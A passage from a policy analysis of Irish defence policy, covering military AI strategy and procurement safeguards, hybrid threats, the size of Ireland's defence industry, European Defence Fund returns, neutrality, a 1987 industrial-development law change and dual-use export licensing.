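
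Writing a separate strategy for each technology is also a lot of work. The March 2023 essay lists EDTs ranging from AI and quantum technology to hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. France might need a policy on each, but Ireland does not, because it has a small defence department and no prospect of building hypersonic missiles. Two member states accounted for over 80% of EU spending on defence research and technology in 2023, so most of the others are closer to Ireland's position than to France's. In the second step, when they choose what to deal with first, these states should leave out most of the list.

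### Is the technology really disruptive?

The framework is based on the assumption that EDTs will be disruptive and that governments need to keep up. Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, is more sceptical. In *Disruptive Technologies for Security and Defence* (2023), Csernatoni proposes studying such technologies partly through "performativity", roughly the idea that a claim can help bring about what it describes. If officials keep saying that AI will transform war, they may attract the money and provoke the rivalry that bring about that transformation.

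Her paper *Weaponizing Innovation?* (2023) critically examines the EU's military AI programmes and the accompanying talk of European "technological sovereignty". Clapp, whose briefing links to that paper, describes how the Commission has expanded its role in defence through industrial and market programmes. This gives some support to the worry that industrial policy can become weapons policy without much debate about the weapons.

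The essay is open to this criticism. One of its headings presents the choice as innovating or lagging behind, and none of its steps raises the possibility that a technology is overrated or that a government's forces do not need it. But the threat is real, since both sides in the war in Ukraine have developed and used AI for military purposes, and a European government would be foolish to ignore that because the word "disruptive" is overused. Csernatoni's work supports adding a question at the start of the process about what problem the technology would solve.

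### From principles to contracts

Goussac and Boulanin argue that a state can put its principles of responsible military AI into practice through procurement, the process by which armed forces buy equipment, because it comes before anyone uses the system. They say officials should ask whether and why they need an AI capability, keep their own ability to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision.

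A ministry has the most influence when it writes the requirements (before inviting bids) and when it signs the contract, which settles what the supplier has to prove and who is responsible for failures. Adding safeguards later is harder and more expensive. Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, such as acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures.

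A strategy might require military AI to be "reliable", and a contract could define what that means for a particular system. For image-recognition software that looks for vehicles in drone footage, the contract could limit how often the software mistakes an ambulance for a military truck. It could also require a test on the army's own footage in rain and at night, and a new test after every major update. The supplier would then know what to build, and the army would have grounds to refuse software that didn't meet the terms.

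This approach has limits. Testing needs technical staff whom many ministries lack, companies may refuse to reveal how their products work, and armed forces are under pressure to buy faster. Traditional procurement is slow. Goussac and Boulanin note that the American F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s to 2011 to go from concept to first deliveries. But a government that speeds up procurement may cut the checks that make its principles effective. The study also found that it was difficult to establish how states were applying their commitments when buying AI, so there is little evidence yet that the approach works.

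Governments need a strategy for military AI as well as procurement rules. Goussac and Boulanin's first step is for procurement rules to refer explicitly to national policies on responsible military AI, which is impossible if a state has none. Given their study, though, a state like Ireland, which will buy most of its military AI, could manage with a short document setting out what its forces may use AI for, who decides, and which tests a product has to pass. That would be quicker to write and easier to revise than the set of strategies in the essay.

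### Heinl's evidence to the Irish parliament

Heinl gave related advice under her own name on 16 May 2023, when she appeared before the Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Foreign Affairs and Defence to discuss disinformation and hybrid threats. According to an Oireachtas notice (2023), the other witnesses were Eileen Culloty, a disinformation researcher at Dublin City University, and Brigid Laffan, president of the European Policy Centre in Brussels.

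Press coverage of the session led with a warning about an AI "arms race". Sherlock (2023), in *Oireachtas committee warned of 'arms race' with AI technologies*, attributes the phrase to Culloty, who was talking not about weapons but about how fast AI can produce disinformation. The phrase does not appear in Heinl's opening statement.

Heinl said little about AI. In the official Oireachtas record (2023), she mentioned it as an example in the last of four emerging trends, the growing use of EDTs to influence people. She called AI "a powerful information tool" that could affect the content, speed and volume of the information that reaches societies and politicians. Her warning was reasonable but general, and she did not propose any measure specific to AI.

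She recommended changes to how the state organises itself. She wanted officials to agree on what hybrid threats are, assess them regularly, and learn more about who is behind them, which would probably require better intelligence. She noted that Ireland had no overarching strategy against hybrid threats, and argued that one would coordinate measures departments were already taking separately. As in the essay, she started with a shared understanding and used an overall framework to bring separate policies together.

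She also recommended measures for society at large. The government should have a way to publish verifiable information, in peacetime as well as in a crisis, and should admit that it does not have all the solutions. She cited the release of secret intelligence before Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a new way to counter disinformation. Her proposals included support for independent research outside government, which is sensible, but the Azure Forum does such research and could benefit.

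Heinl's main foreign example was Finland, whose approach she described in an annex. Under the Finnish model, which the Azure Forum had explained in a March 2022 primer, authorities, companies, civil society organisations, universities and private citizens all help protect society's vital functions. Ireland could copy some of this, but a framework coordinates departments only if one of them has the authority to make the others cooperate. In her opening statement, Heinl did not say which department that should be.

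## What should Ireland do about its defence industry and dual-use technology?

In her February 2026 report, Heinl argues that Ireland has a patchwork of policy documents but no coherent policy on what its defence industry is for. As with hybrid threats, she thinks departments act separately without an overall strategy. She thinks the country's best route to a defence sector is through its civilian technology firms and research institutes, whose work armed forces could adapt. In this argument, she mentions AI only in a list of new technologies.

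Heinl takes up the same themes in two recent commentaries for the Azure Forum. In the first, dated 12 December 2025, she asks whether Ireland can still treat itself as a special case while Europe is under threat. In the second, dated 5 March 2026, she asks why the country has no modern system for governing its defence industry.

### How big is the industry?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of Ireland's defence industry. Heinl's count of about 548 firms comes from Dee (2022), in *Taking Stock of Ireland’s Defence Industry*, a study that IDSA commissioned and Heinl edited. The count covers foreign and domestic firms active in early 2022, concentrated in sectors such as aerospace, computing and construction, so it is not a count of Irish arms makers. The study found no comprehensive data on the sector and called for a rigorous mapping. Four years later, Heinl wrote that nobody had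 published one.

Export estimates vary even more because they measure different things. Heinl cites all the figures below except the last, drawing on sources that include a local newspaper story and a commercial company database. The last figure comes from *Ireland authorised €1.65bn ‘dual-use’ exports last year* (Cunningham, 2026) and covers exports the state licensed, which may differ from what firms shipped.

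| What the estimate covers | Value |
|---|---|
| Products from mechanical parts and chemicals to software (2010 estimate) | €6.74 billion |
| Defence and security exports (undated) | €2.3 billion |
| Military and dual-use exports (2022 study) | €2.4 billion |
| Military equipment only, 2019 | €42.3 million |
| Military equipment only, 2020 | €108.5 million |
| Dual-use exports authorised in 2025 | €1.65 billion |

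Purely military equipment therefore seems to be a few per cent of the trade. This explains why Heinl and the Department of Defence disagree about whether Ireland has a defence industry, since the figures fit both views. The department told its minister in January 2025 that Ireland did not have "a defence industry as such". Heinl replies that it does, though without large home-grown companies that sell whole systems such as ships or aircraft. By September 2025 the government had moved closer to her wording and said Ireland had a strong group of small firms in dual-use technology.

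### The levels of ambition

The Commission on the Defence Forces, on which Heinl sat, gave the government three levels to choose from. Level 1 would keep the forces roughly as they were. Level 2 would fill the most serious gaps in Ireland's ability to deal with an attack on its sovereignty, and let its troops serve in more dangerous missions overseas. Level 3 would give Ireland a full range of conventional defences, comparable to those of similar-sized European countries.

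The government chose Level 2, which meant raising annual defence spending by almost half, to €1.5 billion by 2028. In January 2025 a new government promised to reach Level 2 and then move to Level 3 "as quickly as possible", but its programme left out the 2028 date. Heinl also saw a problem in the minister's asking for costings of Level 3 in February 2025, when the assessment of what the forces would need for it was not due until 2027.

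RTÉ has reported on a newer plan to invest €1.7 billion from 2026 to 2030, or about €340 million a year. This five-year total is easy to confuse with the annual target. In *The EU is preparing for war*, Edward Burke, who lectures in war studies at University College Dublin, considers it well short of what similar-sized EU states have committed. He also expects the government to miss the 2028 deadline because of problems with procurement, recruitment and training.

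This is awkward for Heinl, who wants Ireland to move much faster. She asks whether officials who say the forces cannot absorb more change are still thinking as they did in early 2022, and points to the speed of the state's response to the pandemic. But training a radar technician takes years, even if the government can borrow the money in a week. Burke advises buying cheaper equipment that detects hostile activity at sea and using the country's technology sector. This advice fits Heinl's thesis about civilian firms better than a rush to Level 3 does.

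Her case that Ireland spends too little is stronger. *The Art of Defending*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, cites 2024 figures for 38 European countries. Ireland came last, spending 0.24% of GDP, or €1.29 billion, against an average of 1.74%. Malta spent less in total, €90 million, so Heinl's claim that Ireland has the smallest defence budget in the EU is true only as a share of GDP. Foreign multinationals' profits also inflate Ireland's GDP, which makes the percentage look worse. Ireland spent about €240 per person, more than Malta's roughly €160 but less than half of what neutral Austria spent.

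### What Ireland gets back from the European Defence Fund

Ireland contributes roughly €150 million to the European Defence Fund (EDF) for 2021 to 2027. In 2021 and 2022, Irish bodies took part in seven projects and received €11.6 million. If Ireland pays the same amount each year, it contributed about €43 million over those two years and got back about 27%. For Ireland to break even, Irish bodies would have to win nearly €28 million a year from 2023 to 2027, almost five times their earlier annual average.

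The €150 million is plausible, because it is a little under 2% of the Fund's €8 billion, close to Ireland's usual share of the EU budget. But Heinl gives the same sum for 2017 to 2021, which is probably a mistake, because the Fund started only in 2021 and the two programmes before it had about €590 million in total for the whole EU. Her grant figures stop at 2022, so a few large awards since then could have made them outdated.

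Even with a low return, Ireland may benefit from equipment that others develop. The country's size does not explain the low return, since Cyprus, Bulgaria and Estonia all submitted more projects than Ireland to one of the earlier programmes in 2019 and had higher success rates. Heinl attributes Cyprus's later success in the EDF to more than ten years of deliberate effort.

Universities won most of Ireland's grant money. This supports the part of Heinl's thesis about research institutes, but offers little support for the part about firms. Either firms have not tried to win grants or something is stopping them.

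### What she recommends

Heinl's main recommendation is a national defence industry strategy. It would settle whether Ireland should be able to make anything essential for itself, which niches it should concentrate on, and what each department and agency should do. She leaves most of the content open and says good practice for such strategies is beyond the scope of her report. This is a real gap, given that she calls for a "fundamental redesign". Her other proposals are more concrete.

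Suppose a ten-person company in Cork makes software that finds cracks in bridges, and could retrain it to find vehicles in drone footage. The company may not know that an army would want this. Heinl therefore wants officials to seek out small firms and persuade them to take part. She also wants a full mapping of the sector and a central catalogue of Irish-made products, which would help buyers find the company.

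To apply to the EDF, the company needs partners in other countries. If the project involves secret information, its staff and premises also need security clearance, and Ireland had no system for granting it when Heinl wrote. The Department of Justice had promised one, and a temporary version was apparently close. In April 2026, AB magazine's *Alarm bells ring over resilience* described the process as progressing. Clearances look like the most urgent item on her list, because firms without them cannot join projects that require them.

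The company also needs a customer. The Irish army is small and buys its major equipment abroad, so Heinl wants an industrial participation policy, which would give Irish firms some of the work in contracts with foreign suppliers. A manufacturer that sold drones to Ireland might have to maintain them there or train an Irish company to do it.

As Heinl notes, EU law does not let a government restrict competition simply to create jobs or help the economy, so it needs a security reason. A requirement for maintenance in Ireland is fairly easy to justify, because the forces may need repairs when they cannot send a drone abroad. It would be much harder to defend a rule that the drones must use the Cork company's software.

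Such terms also cost money, because a supplier that has to set up a workshop in Ireland will probably add the expense to its price. Heinl does not estimate how much that might be, but she calls for an analysis of how much Irish defence spending goes on imports. The government should do that analysis before it writes the policy, and should probably start with maintenance, where the military benefit is clearest.

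In January 2026 a minister of state told the Seanad, the upper house of parliament, that the government was already working on "meaningful local participation" in defence contracts, including maintenance, training and technical support.

### Will Europe's defence spending help Irish firms?

The European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published a White Paper on defence in March 2025. It calls for a "massive increase" in spending so that by 2030 Europe can deter an attack, and treats a strong defence industry as essential to deterrence. The accompanying plan is meant to raise over €800 billion, mostly by letting governments exceed the EU's normal budget limits.

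The plan also includes Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases. Ireland signed up in 2025, but McCann FitzGerald notes that the country had not applied for funding, and Heinl doubted that it would need the loans. The public argument for joining was that Ireland could buy equipment faster and more cheaply alongside other countries.

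Heinl warns that none of this will automatically benefit Irish firms. The Department of Finance thought SAFE could create opportunities for small companies, but she could not see what the state was doing to help them take these up. Small firms often lack the staff and contacts to sell abroad, and their home market is too small to bring their costs down. If Ireland spends more on imported equipment, most of the economic benefit will go to the countries that make it.

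This is the most convincing part of her report, and the EDF figures support it. It also weakens the economic case for spending more. If the benefits to industry are uncertain, Ireland should base its defence spending on military need and treat any gain for its firms as a bonus.

### Is a defence industry compatible with neutrality?

Some critics object to the whole direction. Sheridan, in *Defence Forces funding increase must not erode Ireland’s neutrality*, argues that Ireland should resist pressure to copy other countries, because fear can lead it to see threats that do not exist and adopt others' priorities. He does not oppose all spending, but wants more of it to go on people and skills that help keep the peace.

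In July 2025 the Irish parliament's finance committee expressed concern about SAFE and other EU proposals to fund defence, particularly their effect on neutrality. Heinl reports this concern without answering it in detail. The government's position is that EU initiatives should be voluntary and that cooperation does not change Ireland's policy of neutrality. This is right as far as it goes, since Ireland can buy the same radar as France without committing to defend France. But joint purchases may make Ireland dependent on NATO members for parts and upgrades, which could make it harder to stay out of their disputes.

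Heinl's main reply is that neutral countries can have defence industries. Austria and Switzerland do, and Finland and Sweden built theirs while they were neutral. She quotes a paper that calls the supposed conflict between neutrality and a defence industry a "myth", though Fine Gael, now a governing party, published it with its group in the European Parliament. She also cites Finland's policy of keeping enough expertise at home to use its critical systems in all circumstances. This argument applies particularly well to a neutral state, because it has no allies obliged to help it.

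The examples show that the two are compatible in principle, but not that they are easy to combine. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Switzerland refused to let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition to Kyiv, which angered some of its customers. Ireland would face similar choices if its firms supplied parts for other countries' weapons.

Paul Davis of Dublin City University takes a middle position in the Irish Examiner's *Ireland does not need an arms industry — it needs capability*. He says that Ireland should not try to become a weapons manufacturer, but that it can no longer treat defence as a matter of finding the cheapest product that meets the rules. Heinl would probably agree with much of this, since her proposals rely on dual-use firms. The dispute is then mostly about where to draw the line between dual-use technology and weapons manufacturing, which a published strategy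 could do.

Her use of NATO's spending target is less persuasive. In 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for related purposes, including industry. Because 23 of the 27 EU states belong to NATO, Heinl calls this the new "de facto norm" across the EU. But Ireland did not agree to it, and Austria and Switzerland each spent less than 1% in 2024. Spain, a NATO member, said it did not need to spend that much.

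Five per cent of Ireland's 2024 GDP would be about €27 billion a year, roughly what the state spends on health, and nobody in government is proposing to spend that much on defence. The comparison with Austria supports Heinl's point about low spending just as well, and Irish readers can accept it without accepting a target set by NATO, which Ireland has chosen not to join.

### How much does her IDSA role matter?

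*Azure's Amazonian Boss*, an article in the Irish satirical and current affairs magazine The Phoenix, questions whether the Azure Forum is independent and describes it as closely linked to the Western defence industry. Heinl has disclosed her positions at IDSA, but in her report she takes her main figures from the association's 2022 study and praises its work at some length.

Some of her claims do not depend on IDSA. Anyone can check that Ireland lacks a defence industry strategy, and the figures for EDF grants come from The Irish Times. Her connection to IDSA matters more when she says the state should use its contracts to support local firms, because taxpayers might pay more as a result. An independent body should therefore do the mapping and estimate the costs of industrial participation. If IDSA did this work, opponents could easily dismiss the results.

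### What has the government done since?

The most important step is to change a 1987 law. It requires Enterprise Ireland, which supports Irish companies, and IDA Ireland, which attracts foreign ones, to get the government's approval before they engage in or promote "any activity of a primarily military relevance". The Government of Ireland's *Minister Burke secures government approval* sets out a Bill that would delete this requirement. Walsh (2026), in the parliamentary briefing *Industrial Development (Amendment) and Miscellaneous Provisions Bill 2026*, says the Bill's main purpose is to change the grants that the agencies can give to companies.

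The Irish Times' *Irish firms will have greater freedom to work with military* (2026) linked the change to the EU's proposed €409 billion European Competitiveness Fund, which would start in 2028. The Department of Enterprise (2026) said it would remove red tape, and that the agencies would focus on defence, security and resilience, "not on military activity".

This assurance is odd, because the old rule restricts only activity that is primarily military, and if the agencies do not intend to support such activity, they hardly need the change. A better argument for the change is that the old rule is vague and may discourage an agency from helping a firm like the one in Cork, whose product has both civilian and military uses.

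*Minister grilled over 'very sinister' change to Industrial Development Bill* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that the opposition politician Richard Boyd Barrett challenged the change in committee in June. His party, People Before Profit, adds in *Richard Boyd Barrett Sounds Alarm on Government Plans to Reduce Controls* that the government inserted the clause after a parliamentary committee had finished examining the draft Bill. That is a fair complaint about a change that affects neutrality, whatever one thinks of the old rule.

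Vulcan Consulting's *As EU states build industrial ties with Ukraine Ireland risks falling behind* appeared some time after July 2026, while the Bill was still before parliament. The consultancy blames the 1987 rule for Ireland's absence from the joint ventures that many countries have formed with Ukrainian arms firms. This seems too simple, because the rule requires approval but does not ban anything. It also applies to state agencies, so private companies could have formed such ventures without those agencies.

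Ireland also used its EU presidency to promote the industry. The Department of Defence organised a conference in Dublin on 27 November to bring small firms and research organisations together with EU institutions, investors and government agencies. According to the presidency's *Conference on Defence Industry*, the subjects included state support, private funding for defence start-ups and the proposed Competitiveness Fund. This is the sort of outreach Heinl asked for, though one conference will not reach many firms that have never considered selling to an army.

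A few days later the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, urged Irish companies to apply for its €6 billion in defence and security funding. The Irish Times' *Irish companies urged to access EIB’s €6bn war chest* (2026) quotes the bank's vice-president, Robert de Groot, as saying that defence is now about "tech warfare", no longer "guns and bullets". If he is right, Ireland's civilian technology firms have a better chance in this market than they would in one for conventional weapons such as tanks.

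These measures match several of Heinl's recommendations and make it easier for firms to find support and money. But they are not a strategy, because they do not specify what Ireland wants those firms to make or who should be allowed to buy it.

### Who checks the exports?

A company generally needs a licence to export a listed dual-use product outside the EU. The rules come mainly from EU law, and in Ireland the Department of Enterprise decides on applications. It must consider who will use the product and whether they might divert it to a military purpose. Ireland updated its legislation with the Control of Exports Act 2023, which a committee of the Oireachtas (2023) examined that June.

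Ireland authorised €1.65 billion of dual-use exports in 2025. Licences often cover ordinary commercial products, such as network equipment with strong encryption, so the total does not measure arms sales. But Cunningham lists Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the destinations, along with the United States. The case of Israel shows how much licensing depends on officials' judgment.

*Irish officials flagged "high risk" before sign-off on dual-use exports* (Sargent, 2026) used internal government files to show that the Department approved a dozen applications for exports to the Israeli weapons industry in 2023 and 2024, even though officials had raised serious concerns that the goods might be put to military use. The approvals show that a licence requirement is a weak safeguard if the public cannot find out why the state granted a licence. They may still have been lawful, since officials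 can identify a risk and decide that it is acceptable.

AI software may not be subject to this check. Ordinary image-recognition software is probably not on the EU's list of controlled technologies. The state can still require a licence for an unlisted product in some cases, for example if the exporter knows the product is for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The Cork company might therefore be able to sell its retrained software to a foreign army without a licence, depending on the country and on exactly what the software does.

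The most serious omission in Heinl's report is export controls, which she barely discusses even though she suggests that a strategy could promote exports. The department that decides on export licences is also responsible for the agencies that help companies sell abroad, and the Bill would give those agencies more freedom to work with military customers. Ireland could keep both functions in one department if it published its reasons for approving high-risk exports and had someone outside the department review them. It should settle this before it encourages more firms to enter the market, because it will be much harder to refuse a licence to a small company that has built its business around a foreign army.
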